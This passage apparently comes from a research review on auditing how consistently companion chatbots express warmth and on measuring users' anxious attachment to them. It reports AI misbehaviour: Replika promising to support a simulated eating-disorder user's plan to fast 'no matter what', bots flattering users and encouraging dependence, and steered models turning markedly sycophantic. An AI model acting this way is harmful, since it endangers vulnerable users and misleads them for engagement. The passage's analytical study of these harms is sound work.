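*Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations* (2026) has a language model rate the warmth of each reply from 0 to 3, then rescales the rating to between 0 and 1. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, used a measure called SocioT Warmth, which needs no rater. An older language model, GPT-2, calculates how likely the text is to follow the words "The friend said" and the words "The stranger said". The higher the first probability is relative to the second, the higher the warmth score. This captures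 how intimate the language is, so it could presumably give a high score to a friend's teasing.

To judge responsiveness, a rater needs to see the user's message and the earlier conversation as well as the reply. The rater can then ask whether the reply addresses what the user said, whether it fits what the user wanted and whether it overlooks something important.

Ibrahim and colleagues also provide a way to check that the warmth and responsiveness scores measure different things. To train warmer models, they had thousands of chatbot replies rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. An auditor can score both versions of each reply. The warm version should score higher on warmth and about the same on responsiveness. If both scores rise, the scorer is counting effusiveness as responsiveness. A warmer bot can even be less responsive, because the models trained on the warm replies made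 more factual errors (7.4 percentage points more on average, and 11.9 when the user sounded sad).

### Checking the scorer against people

The percentage of cases in which software agrees with human raters can be misleading when most replies fall into one category. Juneja and Lomidze's software matched human judgments of whether a Replika reply was harmful in 86.8 percent of 250 cases. But it classified only 15.2 percent of all replies as harmful, so a program that called every reply harmless would have scored about 85 percent. An audit of a mostly warm bot has the same problem. Cohen's kappa avoids it by correcting for agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

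In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) asked experts, crowdworkers and language models to rate 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Across 21 questions, the median kappa was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between the experts and the best-studied model. The model was also more reliable than the crowdworkers. A well-tested model can therefore do most of the scoring, although experts agree only moderately with each other.

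Agreement among experts depended heavily on what they were asked to rate. They largely agreed on whether a reply explored the other person's feelings (0.76), since they could look for questions in the reply. They often disagreed on whether it communicated an understanding of those feelings (0.29). Yet in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026), a language model agreed with people better on this kind of understanding (0.75 on a different measure of agreement) than on expressed emotion (0.60). So auditors can't assume that warmth is easier to score than understanding. They need to check agreement on both using conversations with the bot in question, preferably with questions about things a rater can point to in the text.

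A scorer can also be reliable enough to rank bots but too noisy to measure inconsistency. When Liu and colleagues ran their judges a second time, the ranking of the 28 models hardly changed, but random errors cancel out over hundreds of conversations. In a study of inconsistency they don't, because every error looks like a change in the bot. The simplest safeguard is to score a sample of replies twice and see how often the scores differ. All the replies should also be saved and scored together in random order, with one version of the scoring model, because an update to the scorer could otherwise look like an update to the bot. Liu and colleagues also found that models give higher scores to replies by models from the same company, so the judges should come from several companies.

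### Four measures and three bots

Let x₁, x₂, … xₙ be the warmth scores of successive conversations with one account. Four measures describe the sequence.

Mean: M = Σ xᵢ / n

Standard deviation: SD = √( Σ (xᵢ − M)² / n )

Mean squared successive difference: MSSD = Σ (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)² / (n − 1)

Entropy rate: H = −Σᵢ p(i) Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

The mean is the average level of warmth, and the standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from it. The mean squared successive difference is the average of the squared changes in warmth from each conversation to the next, so it depends on the order of the scores as well as their spread.

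The entropy rate measures how unpredictable a bot's warmth is, in bits per conversation. The auditor first sorts the conversations into states, such as warm and cool, and then calculates −Σᵢ p(i) Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i), where p(i) is the share of conversations in state i and p(j|i) is the probability that state j follows state i. A bot whose next state is as uncertain as the toss of a fair coin has an entropy rate of 1 bit, and one whose next state is certain has a rate of 0.

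Three hypothetical bots are each warm (1) in half of their conversations and cool (0) in the other half. From one conversation to the next, the "streaky" bot stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and the "coin-toss" bot with probability 0.5. The "alternating" bot always switches.

| Bot | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean squared successive difference | Entropy rate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
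| Streaky | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| Coin-toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Alternating | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The streaky bot switches in one conversation out of ten. Each switch has a squared difference of 1² and the other nine conversations have a squared difference of 0, so the mean squared successive difference is 0.1. The bot's entropy rate is −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1), or 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47. This value is the same after warm and cool conversations, so no further averaging is necessary.

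The three bots have the same mean and standard deviation. Their mean squared successive differences differ, but the highest value belongs to the alternating bot, whose user knows exactly what to expect after a few days. Only the entropy rate ranks the coin-toss bot as the least predictable, so of the four measures it is the closest to the uncertainty that attachment theory associates with anxiety.

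The entropy rate has limitations too. It is 0 for the alternating bot, for a bot that is always warm and for one that is always cold. It ignores the size of a change, so a bot that switches at random between affectionate and slightly less affectionate gets the same 1 bit as one that switches between adoration and contempt. It is also a poor measure of how long cool spells last. The streaky bot's cool spells last ten conversations on average, which could be very hard on a user even though each day is fairly easy to predict from the last.

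How inconsistent a bot seems also depends on how often the user talks to it. Someone who talks to the streaky bot only once every ten steps has a 0.55 probability of finding it in the same state as last time. For her, its entropy rate is 0.99 bits, almost the same as a coin toss. An audit should therefore report how far apart its conversations were and, if possible, space them as real users do.

### Adding the user's state

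A user might be distressed in half of her conversations, at random. One bot could turn cool whenever she is distressed and be warm otherwise, while another could be warm only when she is distressed and businesslike the rest of the time. Both would have a mean of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.5, a mean squared successive difference of 0.5 and an entropy rate of 1 bit, the same as the coin-toss bot. Warmth scores alone therefore cannot distinguish a bot that turns cool when its user needs comfort from one that comforts her, or either from one whose warmth is unrelated to her distress.

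Contingency can be measured as a difference between two averages:

C = mean warmth when the user is distressed − mean warmth when she is not

The correlation between the user's distress and the bot's warmth is −1 for the bot that abandons her, +1 for the one that comforts her and 0 for the coin-toss bot. The first two bots are completely predictable from how she feels. She knows how she feels, so she could learn the pattern, but learning that a bot will reliably let her down would hardly reassure her.

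The auditor decides at random when the simulated user is distressed, so a value of C well away from 0 shows that her distress changes the bot's warmth. Records of real users are harder to interpret, since a user may be upset because the bot was cold the day before.

Distress is only one thing that warmth might depend on. With enough data, a regression can estimate several effects at once:

warmth = a + b × distress + c × days since last visit + d × messages sent the day before

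Here b serves as C. A negative c means the bot is cooler after an absence, and a positive d means its affection depends on how much attention the user has given it. The variation the regression doesn't explain is where to look for unpredictability.

Returns after an absence need this kind of treatment because the usual correction for uneven gaps can hide a cold welcome. *Implicit learning across varying temporal scales*, a study of people's moods, divides each change by the time between the two ratings before squaring it, which stops missing days from inflating the result. But if a bot's warmth drops from 1 to 0 while its user is away for ten days, the change shrinks to 0.1 and its square to 0.01, so the cold welcome barely affects the result.

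### How much data the entropy rate needs

The method comes from the mother-and-baby research described earlier, which sorts each moment of play into one of eight combinations of sight, sound and touch, including none of the three. Davis and colleagues report a correlation of 0.5 between entropy rates from the first and second halves of a ten-minute session. A bot auditor can also split the record in half and compare the entropy rates. If they differ widely, the record is too short.

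Vegetabile, Molet and colleagues (2017) tested the calculation on simulated sequences with eight states in *Estimating the Entropy Rate of Finite Markov Chains*. About 250 observations were enough for a predictable sequence, but a nearly random one needed about 1,000. Shorter records made random behaviour look more predictable than it was. Ten accounts over 30 days give 290 day-to-day transitions, which can be pooled if all ten bots behave alike. That may be enough for two states, which have only four possible transitions, compared with 64 for eight states.

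The formula is also accurate only if the next state depends on just the latest one. Suppose a bot repeats the pattern warm, warm, cool, cool. After a warm conversation, the next is equally likely to be warm or cool, so the formula gives 1 bit. But anyone who remembers the last two conversations can predict the next perfectly. Vegetabile and colleagues found the same bias in their simulations when they looked back too few steps. The auditor should repeat the calculation using the last two or three conversations and check whether the result falls, though this requires more data.

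Another assumption is that the bot's habits stay the same throughout the record. A model update can change those habits, so each version needs its own calculation.

Scoring errors have a surprisingly large effect. If a scorer wrongly labels one reply in ten as cool, at random, a bot that is always warm will appear to have an entropy rate of 0.47 bits, the same as the streaky bot's. Similarly, a bot whose scores hover around the cutoff between warm and cool will seem to switch constantly. It is better to set the cutoff in advance and check whether moving it slightly changes the result.

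### What existing tools measure

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tests how chatbots respond when people treat them as companions. Its 31 themes, such as grief, loneliness and naming the AI, come from Reddit posts by ChatGPT users, and language models wrote 368 prompts on them. Four models from 2025 answered each prompt once. Another model, Qwen-3, then rated how far each answer encouraged companionship, for example by flattering the user or prolonging the chat, and how far it set boundaries, for example by suggesting human support.

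All four models encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries, Gemma-3 most and Phi-4 least. Claude-4 was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when users spoke of love or friendship, but it set few boundaries when they revealed they were vulnerable. This comparison roughly measures contingency, because it shows how the same model's behavior changes with the user's needs.

However, one answer to each prompt can't show variability or unpredictability. Repeating the 368 prompts on 20 different days would show how much a model's answers vary, but only in the first reply of a conversation. It would miss persona drift, lost memories and the bot's ability to repair a bad moment. The ratings also don't measure warmth, since an answer can be affectionate and still encourage the user to see her friends. Kaffee and colleagues also found that longer answers were more likely to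 show any of the traits, so a bot whose answers varied only in length could seem to vary in character. An auditor should check for the same effect in warmth scores.

*Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) tracked emotions from turn to turn in 17,822 conversations that users had posted on Reddit as screenshots. Software scored every message for eight emotions, including joy, sadness, anger and love. The researchers used regression to predict each emotion in the bot's reply from all eight in the user's message. The bots' replies tended to match the user's emotion. When users were sad, the replies expressed more sadness and optimism but less joy.

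This regression measures contingency, and an auditor could run it with warmth in place of the eight emotions. The existing results combine many bots and users, so they don't show how consistent any one bot is. If half the bots always comforted sad users and the other half never did, the average would look the same as if every bot did so half the time. The median conversation had only six turns, too few to show how a bot changes from day to day. People also tend to post striking exchanges, and the researchers kept only conversations in which the user had expressed a strong emotion.

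### Apt changes and customized bots

An audit shouldn't count every cool reply as a fault, because a good companion's tone should sometimes change. An audit that did so would have rated Replika highly in Juneja and Lomidze's tests, where 91 percent of its replies supported or mirrored what the user had said and almost none expressed disapproval. When a simulated user with an eating disorder planned to eat nothing the next day, the bot promised to support her in sticking to the plan, "no matter what".

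To avoid this, the auditor can calculate variability and unpredictability separately for each kind of conversation, so that a firm answer to a dangerous plan is never compared with a cheerful answer about lunch. The responsiveness score then helps the auditor interpret the variation that remains within each kind. A cool reply is not a lapse if it fits the situation, but a cool reply to an ordinary greeting that got a tender answer the day before probably is.

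Customized bots also complicate the comparison. Some users ask for a sarcastic or aloof partner, and role-play was one of the main themes in the conversations Chu and colleagues collected, so a cruel line may be part of a story the user is enjoying. An audit should cover the default character and several popular custom ones, keep the settings fixed within each account, and compare each bot with its own usual level of warmth. In records from real users, the auditor also needs to know when users edited their bot's personality, because the changes they made will otherwise look like inconsistency.

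If a user asked for a moody character, the auditor should still report its mood swings. Her request may affect who is responsible for them, but it doesn't make the bot more predictable, and she may not have foreseen how living with it would feel.

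## Measuring anxious attachment to a bot

An audit can show that a companion bot is unpredictable, but researchers have to question or observe its users to find out whether they are anxious about it. Psychologists do not yet agree that a bond with a bot is an attachment. If it isn't, a high score on an attachment questionnaire may reflect something other than anxious attachment.

### Whether these bonds are attachments

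In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School argues that users form attachments to companion bots. Researchers usually recognize an attachment by four markers. People stay close to the attachment figure (proximity maintenance), suffer when they lose it (separation distress), turn to it for comfort (safe haven) and draw on it for the confidence to do other things (secure base). De Freitas finds all four among users of companion bots.

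The evidence for proximity maintenance includes interviews with 14 Replika users who talked to the app every day. Some kept it open while they worked. In a survey, Replika users felt closer to their bot than to anyone except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users felt less close to ChatGPT than to any of the people they rated. The ratings are better evidence because daily use could just be a habit, but feeling close to someone is different from seeking them out when frightened.

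The case for separation distress is stronger. Replika users expected to mourn their bot more than any other app, brand, game character, voice assistant or car, though less than a beloved pet. But they did not expect its loss to disappoint them noticeably more, which suggests they were imagining something other than a customer's annoyance.

De Freitas cites, as evidence of a safe haven, an experiment in which talking to a companion bot relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. But a stranger is not an attachment figure, so this relief can't prove attachment. De Freitas concedes that the evidence for a secure base is the most tentative. In one six-week study, students who used a wellness bot came to feel more connected to their university, but such studies rarely compare a bot with other kinds of support.

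*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* that covered 12 studies. The reviewers accepted that people form personally meaningful connections with robots and chatbots, but thought the studies fell short of showing either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They described people's involvement as a wide spectrum.

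The two sides seem to differ mainly in how much proof they require. De Freitas gathers the markers from separate studies of different people, which do not show that any one person displays all four towards the same bot. A stricter test would require that and also rule out simpler explanations, such as habit or the loss of a useful service. For addiction, critics want evidence of negative consequences or impaired functioning, which heavy use alone does not provide.

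*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* (Lakhan, 2026) proposes an experiment that could narrow the disagreement. It would compare how people react to an interruption of a familiar bot and of an unfamiliar one with the same abilities, speed and information about the user. If people took the interruption of the familiar bot harder, lost convenience could not explain the difference.

Researchers can study inconsistent warmth without first settling whether a bot gives its users confidence to explore the world, because a user can fear that a bot will reject her even if it gives her no such confidence. De Freitas suggests that app updates may induce anxious attachment by making support seem unreliable, but cites no study that tested this.

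### Questionnaires about human partners

Many researchers use a version of the Experiences in Close Relationships inventory. In the revised version, each dimension has 18 statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). *Untangling Relational Ties* quotes one of the anxiety statements: "I often worry that my partner will not want to stay with me".

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, used a 12-item short-form questionnaire with six anxiety statements, including "I need a lot of reassurance that I am loved by my partner". Agreeing with another of the six, "I do not often worry about being abandoned", indicates low anxiety, so researchers subtract that answer from 8 before averaging. Someone who answers 2 to that statement and 6, 4, 3, 5 and 6 to the others scores (6 + 6 + 4 + 3 + 5 + 6) / 6 = 5. In Wang's sample of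 young ChatGPT users, a score above 4.67 put a person in the most anxious quarter.

Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer a scale's items, was an acceptable 0.70 for the six items in that sample. *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness* (Ciriello, Gal and Turel, 2026) used a different 12-item version, and the alpha for its anxiety items was 0.88. The two short forms contain different statements, so a score of 4 on one may not be equivalent to a score of 4 on the other.

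Sorting people into types makes comparison even harder. Wang's team classed 27 percent of its participants as secure and Ciriello's team 55 percent, but the teams probably used different cutoffs, so these figures don't show that companion users are more secure than ChatGPT users. Both teams report splitting their samples at the median, which should put about half of the people in the low-anxiety group, yet 65 percent of Ciriello's sample were in that group. Keeping the original scores instead of sorting people into types avoids this problem.

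If people complete these questionnaires before they first use a bot and again much later, researchers can see whether anxiety spreads to their human relationships and whether those who were already anxious react more. But the word "partner" is ambiguous. In Ciriello's survey, 26 percent of companion users described their bot as a romantic partner. Some of them may have had the bot in mind when they rated statements about partners. If so, a rise in their scores would not show that anxiety had spread. Researchers should state in the instructions that the statements are about people.

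### Questionnaires about one particular bot

Researchers can measure whether a user is anxious about the bot itself by adapting the relationship-specific form of the inventory. It has nine statements about one named person, six for avoidance and three for anxiety. One anxiety statement is "I often worry that this person doesn't really care for me", and another expresses a fear of abandonment. Researchers can easily replace "this person" with the bot's name, and they could use the same statements to measure temporary unease by asking how the user feels "right now".

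The form works well for human relationships. Among the Czech young adults in *Are one’s attachment avoidance toward a particular person and his/her placement of ...*, alpha for the three anxiety items ranged from 0.73 for mothers to 0.88 for friends. Participants also indicated each person's place in their attachment hierarchy, the order in which they turn to people for closeness and support. Those who placed someone higher were much less avoidant towards that person (correlations of −.43 to −.60) but only slightly less anxious (−.10 to −.27). How much a user relies on a bot may therefore be a poor guide to how anxious she is about it, so researchers should ask about both.

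The statements may mean something different when the partner is software. A user who agrees that her bot doesn't really care for her may be stating what she believes is a fact about computers, without worrying about it. The statement about abandonment could make her think of the company going bankrupt. Before relying on the scores, researchers should ask a small group of users to explain their answers aloud.

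A three-item scale is also coarse. If a user changes her answer to one statement by one point, her average changes by a third of a point, and the effect of certainty in Righetti's study of couples was only half a point. Researchers could add statements about the relevant fear, such as "I worry that it will be cold the next time I open the app", but they would have to test them first.

### Questionnaires about AI

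In 2025, Fan Yang and Atsushi Oshio of Waseda University in Japan designed the Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale to measure anxious attachment to a bot. Cosmos' *Is your chatbot your friend?* reports that they ran two pilot studies and then a main study with 265 participants, about 39 percent of whom saw AI as a constant, dependable presence. A later study, *Beyond Overlap*, used seven items, such as "I often ask AI to show more feeling and affection", with answers from 1 to 7, and found an alpha of 0.82.

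That item describes reassurance seeking, which is part of attachment anxiety. But it is about AI in general, so someone who is at ease with ChatGPT and anxious about her Replika has no clear way to answer. She might also ask for more affection because the bot is always emotionally flat, or because she enjoys affection.

A low anxiety score is ambiguous too, because it can reflect indifference as well as security. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) introduces a scale for the strength of a person's emotional bond with AI. People with stronger bonds were less avoidant towards AI (−.38) but more anxious about it (.54). The Czech participants, by contrast, were slightly less anxious about those they placed higher in their hierarchy. The measures differ, but a likely reason for the contrast is that many people feel no bond with AI at all. Someone who uses a chatbot only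 for spreadsheets has no reason to fear its rejection, so she scores low on anxiety without being securely attached to it.

A perfectly consistent bot might raise its users' anxiety scores simply by making them fonder of it, since they would then have something to lose. This could mislead a researcher studying inconsistency. Researchers therefore need to measure the strength of the bond as well, and to compare users of inconsistent bots with users of consistent ones whose bonds are about as strong.

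The 15-item AI Attachment Scale measures bond strength but has no items about anxiety. According to Lakhan, it covers emotional closeness, the use of AI in place of human contact, and moral regard for AI. Its developers tested it on 1,259 people in five studies. Andree Hartanto, one of the developers, told Research@SMU (2026) that without valid measures it is hard to know whether a study concerns attachment, dependency, liking, trust or general technology use.

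### Emotional dependence and responsiveness

Researchers most often confuse attachment anxiety with emotional dependence. Someone can be unable to do without a bot while feeling sure that it will always be kind. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI measured emotional dependence in a four-week trial of chatbot use and included an item about the chatbot distancing itself from the user. That item comes close to measuring fear of rejection, so anyone studying inconsistent warmth should report the answers to it separately. In a total score, the items about needing the chatbot would obscure a user's worry about distance.

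Many other measures mix emotional with practical dependence, a problem noted in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*. Some researchers adapted questionnaires on internet or smartphone addiction. A programmer who panics when a chatbot goes offline before a deadline may score high on these for reasons unrelated to affection. Definitions of addiction and attachment also overlap. Another review, *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, cites one that defines generative AI addiction as excessive attachment to AI combined with difficulty stopping.

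Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, found that the scales also don't match what people call dependence. They surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly, and 74 agreed that they were dependent. On average, even these 74 disagreed with the statements in existing dependence scales. Their median answer to "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" was 1 out of 5, the same as the median for the other respondents.

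Their own descriptions explain much of the gap. They meant that they used chatbots constantly to save effort and handed over tasks such as schoolwork and decisions. Some turned to a chatbot to calm down, but only five of the 74 reported using one for companionship. So the scales may be measuring emotional dependence correctly, since most of these people were describing something else. Asking companion users whether they feel "dependent" would also confuse emotional dependence with practical reliance.

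The Perceived Partner Responsiveness Scale, an 18-item questionnaire, measures how well people feel a partner understands and values them. Hsieh and Oh (2024), in *Users' Attachment Styles and ChatGPT Interaction*, gave it to 322 ChatGPT users. The scale does not measure anxiety, but repeating a few of its items after each conversation would show whether users notice the inconsistency that an audit has found. If they don't notice it, it is less likely to be causing any anxiety they report.

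| Questionnaire | What it asks about | What it can help to test |
|---|---|---|
| Experiences in Close Relationships, full or short form | Human partners in general | Whether anxiety spreads to human relationships, and whether people who were already anxious react more |
| Relationship-specific form, reworded | One named bot | Whether users become anxious about that bot, and, if repeated often, whether the anxiety fades |
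| Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale | AI in general | Anxiety about AI, without showing which bot it concerns |
| Emotional dependence items | Needing the chatbot | A separate harm, apart from the item on distancing |
| Perceived Partner Responsiveness Scale | How understanding the bot seems | Whether users notice the bot's inconsistency |

### Signs of anxiety in chat logs

People may not admit, or even realize, that they are anxious about a bot, so researchers can also look in their messages for three signs suggested by attachment theory. Users may seek reassurance by asking whether the bot still loves them. They may check on it after a cool reply, by returning sooner than usual or opening the app with nothing to discuss. They may also protest by accusing it of neglect, threatening to leave or pointedly going silent.

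None of these measures means much by itself, because some people ask for affection often and others never do. Comparing each user's behavior after cool replies with her own behavior after warm ones is more informative. Suppose a user sought reassurance within her next five messages after 12 of 40 cool replies (30 percent) and 6 of 120 warm ones (5 percent). The difference of 25 percentage points shows that she seeks reassurance more often after the bot is cool.

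But that may only be a temporary and sensible reaction. A stronger sign of lasting anxiety would be if the user gradually asked for reassurance more often in conversations where the bot had been warm throughout, because she would then be reacting to a lapse in warmth that she expected. Anyone reading the logs would still have to exclude role-play, where "do you love me?" may be a line in a story, and troubleshooting, where a user repeats a question to check whether a filter is blocking it. Lakhan likewise warns that trying to restore a changed companion is not enough to show a problem.

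Some signs of attachment anxiety appear in real chat logs. Wang and colleagues analyzed 19,930 short messages from people who had exported their ChatGPT histories, which spanned three months to three years. Using software that counts types of words, they found that people with higher attachment anxiety used more emotional words (a correlation of .31), more words such as "I" and "me" (.28) and more language about the future (.28). These three correlations remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing about 80 features of the messages.

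The number of messages a person sent had almost no relation to attachment anxiety (.05). If companion users resemble these ChatGPT users, a company can't tell from message counts whether its users are anxious. The researchers also read 100 messages from highly anxious users and found that 59 asked for technical or homework help, while 13 were self-expression, including "Can you please love me?"

Word counts are far too weak a measure to identify an anxious individual. At a correlation of .31, anxiety accounts for about 10 percent of the differences in emotional language between people. The study also measured participants' anxiety in human relationships, so the same words may not indicate anxiety about a bot.

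Using the logs seriously threatens users' privacy. Wang and colleagues point out that removing names and addresses would not hide a person's attachment style, because it shows in how they write. They also describe how a company could exploit it, for instance by putting up a paywall when a user seems to need reassurance. A researcher who develops a better detector of anxious users may give companies the means to do this.

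Lakhan recommends using records only with consent and collecting as little intimate content as possible. Researchers could limit what they collect by running the analysis on the participant's own phone and receiving only the counts, such as how many requests for reassurance followed cool replies. They would still need some full conversations to check the software's counts, but these could come from a small group who agreed to share them.

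### Anxious people may choose bots

Even a perfect questionnaire would not show what made bot users anxiously attached. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 adults are anxiously attached, and that companion bots have no effect on attachment. If 30 percent of the anxious adults and 10 percent of the others start using a bot, there will be 60 anxious users and 80 others. A survey would then find that 43 percent of users are anxious, compared with 16 percent of non-users.

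Now suppose that a year later all the anxious users are still there but half of the others have left. The share of anxious users will have risen to 60 percent. Long-term users will look more anxious than new ones, as if the bot had made them anxious, although nobody has changed.

Two studies give good reason to suspect this kind of selection. Heng and Zhang, in *Attachment Anxiety and Problematic Use of Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), surveyed 504 Chinese adults who used conversational AI. People with more attachment anxiety had a stronger emotional bond with the AI (a correlation of .50) and more problematic use (.48), which included trying and failing to cut down. In Wang's study, more anxious people were also more emotionally engaged with ChatGPT (.40), but they were not significantly more worried about relying on it.

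Heng and Zhang then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things passes through a third. They concluded that emotional bonding with the AI accounted for 38.7 percent of the effect of attachment anxiety on problematic use. In their account, anxious people bond with the AI, which leads to compulsive use. Attachment anxiety did not predict problematic use among people who tended not to see AI as human.

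The analysis can't establish that order of events, because the participants answered all the questions at one time. The correlations show why. The bond and problematic use had a correlation of .80, so the link between anxiety and problematic use, after allowing for the bond, is

(0.475 − 0.502 × 0.799) / √((1 − 0.502²)(1 − 0.799²)) ≈ 0.14

Most of the original .48 has disappeared, as expected if anxiety leads to a bond with an AI and the bond leads to heavy use. But most of it would also disappear if the bond made people both more anxious and more compulsive, or if compulsive use created the bond and the bond created anxiety. The first explanation is selection, while in the other two the AI makes people anxious. The formula is the same for all three, so we can't distinguish them with these data.

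The 38.7 percent figure is also uncertain. Based on the three correlations alone, the share passing through the bond would be about 79 percent. Heng and Zhang's model also included people's tendency to see AI as human, along with age, sex and education, so the result depends heavily on which other variables are in the model. The correlation between bonding and problematic use is .80, which is high enough that the two sets of questions may partly measure the same thing.

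Other studies are less clear about who bonds with bots. Hsieh and Oh found that attachment style had no significant effect on how people used ChatGPT. Ciriello and colleagues surveyed 277 users of companion bots, recruited mainly from Replika communities, and found that the link between loneliness and intimacy with the bot depended on attachment style. For each additional point of loneliness on a seven-point scale, intimacy changed by the following amounts.

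| Attachment style | Change in intimacy per point of loneliness | 
|---|---|
| Secure | −0.17 (not significant) |
| Avoidant | +0.37 |
| Anxious | +0.10 (not significant) |
| High in both anxiety and avoidance | +0.26 |

The clearest increases were among people high in avoidance, with or without anxiety. They may find closeness easier with a partner that makes no demands. For anxious people who were not avoidant, the estimate was consistent with anything from a slight decrease to a moderate increase. That group had only about 50 people, so the survey could easily have missed a real effect.

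The survey measured how loneliness was related to intimacy among people who already used a bot, so it can't show whether anxious people are more likely to use one in the first place. It also had no questions about whether people were anxious about the bot or how consistent the bot had been. Ciriello and colleagues suggest that a company's power to change a companion may heighten anxiety in insecure users, but they can't test this with their data. They also acknowledge that intimacy with a bot could affect loneliness, instead of the other way round.

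Anxious people are quick to see rejection, so their ratings of how consistent their bot is could be correlated with their anxiety even if every bot behaved identically. Consistency scores from an audit avoid this bias, but anxious users might still change how the bot behaves, for example by pressing it for reassurance until it repeats a stock phrase.

Measuring people before they start using a companion bot, and repeatedly afterwards, is a large improvement, but the results can still mislead because people do not start at random moments. A breakup can make someone more afraid of rejection and also lead her to start using a bot that same week, so the bot would appear to have caused the rise in her scores.

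## Testing whether inconsistency is the cause

Random assignment would solve this problem, because people who have just been through a breakup would be as likely to get one bot as another. Several randomized trials have varied how friendly a chatbot was, whether it spoke or typed, or whether people had one at all. No published trial appears to have varied how consistent a companion bot's warmth was while keeping its average warmth the same. However, one of the existing trials provides a precise way to set a bot's warmth and some idea of how large the effects might be.

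### A trial that set how friendly a bot was

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, gave people chatbots that differed in how hard they tried to form a relationship. All the bots ran on the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B, and the researchers changed its behaviour with a steering vector.

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them in a series of layers before it predicts the next word. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer while the model is writing:

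new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

To train the vector, Kirk and colleagues had language models write about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a distant one. They trained it so that adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the distant ones more likely. The multiplier λ controls how much of the vector is added, and the trial set it to −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1. At −1 the bot was cold and formal, at 0 it was the ordinary model, and at +1 it joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have its own experiences and showed a personal interest in the user.

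The researchers steered the model rather than instructing it to be warm or cold, because users can talk a model out of its instructions. In simulated chats, a user asked the bot halfway through to talk like a close friend or to act more like a tool. The relationship-seeking scores of instructed models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while those of strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

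In a calibration study, 297 people rated conversations on scales such as "cold" to "warm" and "tool" to "friend". Their ratings rose linearly with λ, and the bot's language stayed coherent between −1 and +1. The researchers therefore dropped the more extreme settings of −1.5 and +1.5.

The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race, with about 400 at each setting. They talked to their bot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional topics and half debated government policy. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

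Every Friday, participants rated statements about the bot from 0 to 100. The statement for separation distress was "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". The table gives the average difference between people with relationship-seeking bots (λ above 0) and those with relationship-avoiding bots (λ below 0).

| Marker of attachment | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Separation distress | +6.0 |
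| Feeling understood by the bot | +10.3 |
| Reliance on the bot | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |

Attachment peaked at +0.5 and was lower at +1, possibly because people find an overly emotional machine off-putting. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 corresponds to a setting of about +0.28, not far below the peak.

Separation distress rose by 1.9 points a week on average, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking bots. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. Users also felt less and less understood over time. They rated the relationship-seeking bots 11 points more engaging than the distant ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. After a month, the two groups did not differ detectably in emotional or social health.

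To check these ratings against behaviour, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to the bot or finish at once. Pay was fixed, so people who said goodbye spent extra time without earning more. Of those who took part, 44 percent said goodbye, most often at moderate settings. Goodbyes were also fairly common at −1, where the bot had been cold all month. At that setting, 15.8 percent of those who said goodbye felt more negative about the bot afterwards, compared with 2.0 to 3.5 percent at the other settings.

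This is strong evidence that a bot's friendliness affects how attached people become in a month. But each person kept the same setting throughout, so the trial can't show the effects of inconsistent warmth. It also didn't measure attachment anxiety.

The vector changed sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, as well as warmth. In benchmark tests, the model's rate of sycophancy rose from 37 percent at −1.5 to 89 percent at +1.5, so some of the effects may come from flattery.

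Half the participants had a bot that remembered earlier conversations. They clearly noticed, but memory made little difference to most outcomes. This suggests that a bot with no memory is nearly as attractive as one with a good memory. A bot that remembers only some of the time might still be worse than either.

### What other trials varied

The MIT and OpenAI trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also lasted four weeks. The researchers assigned 981 people to a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They detected no significant effect of these conditions on loneliness, socializing with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use. With roughly 330 people in each text or voice group, they could easily have missed effects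 smaller than about 0.2 standard deviations.

People who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes regardless of their condition. But they chose how much to use it, so people who were already lonely or dependent may have spent longer chatting.

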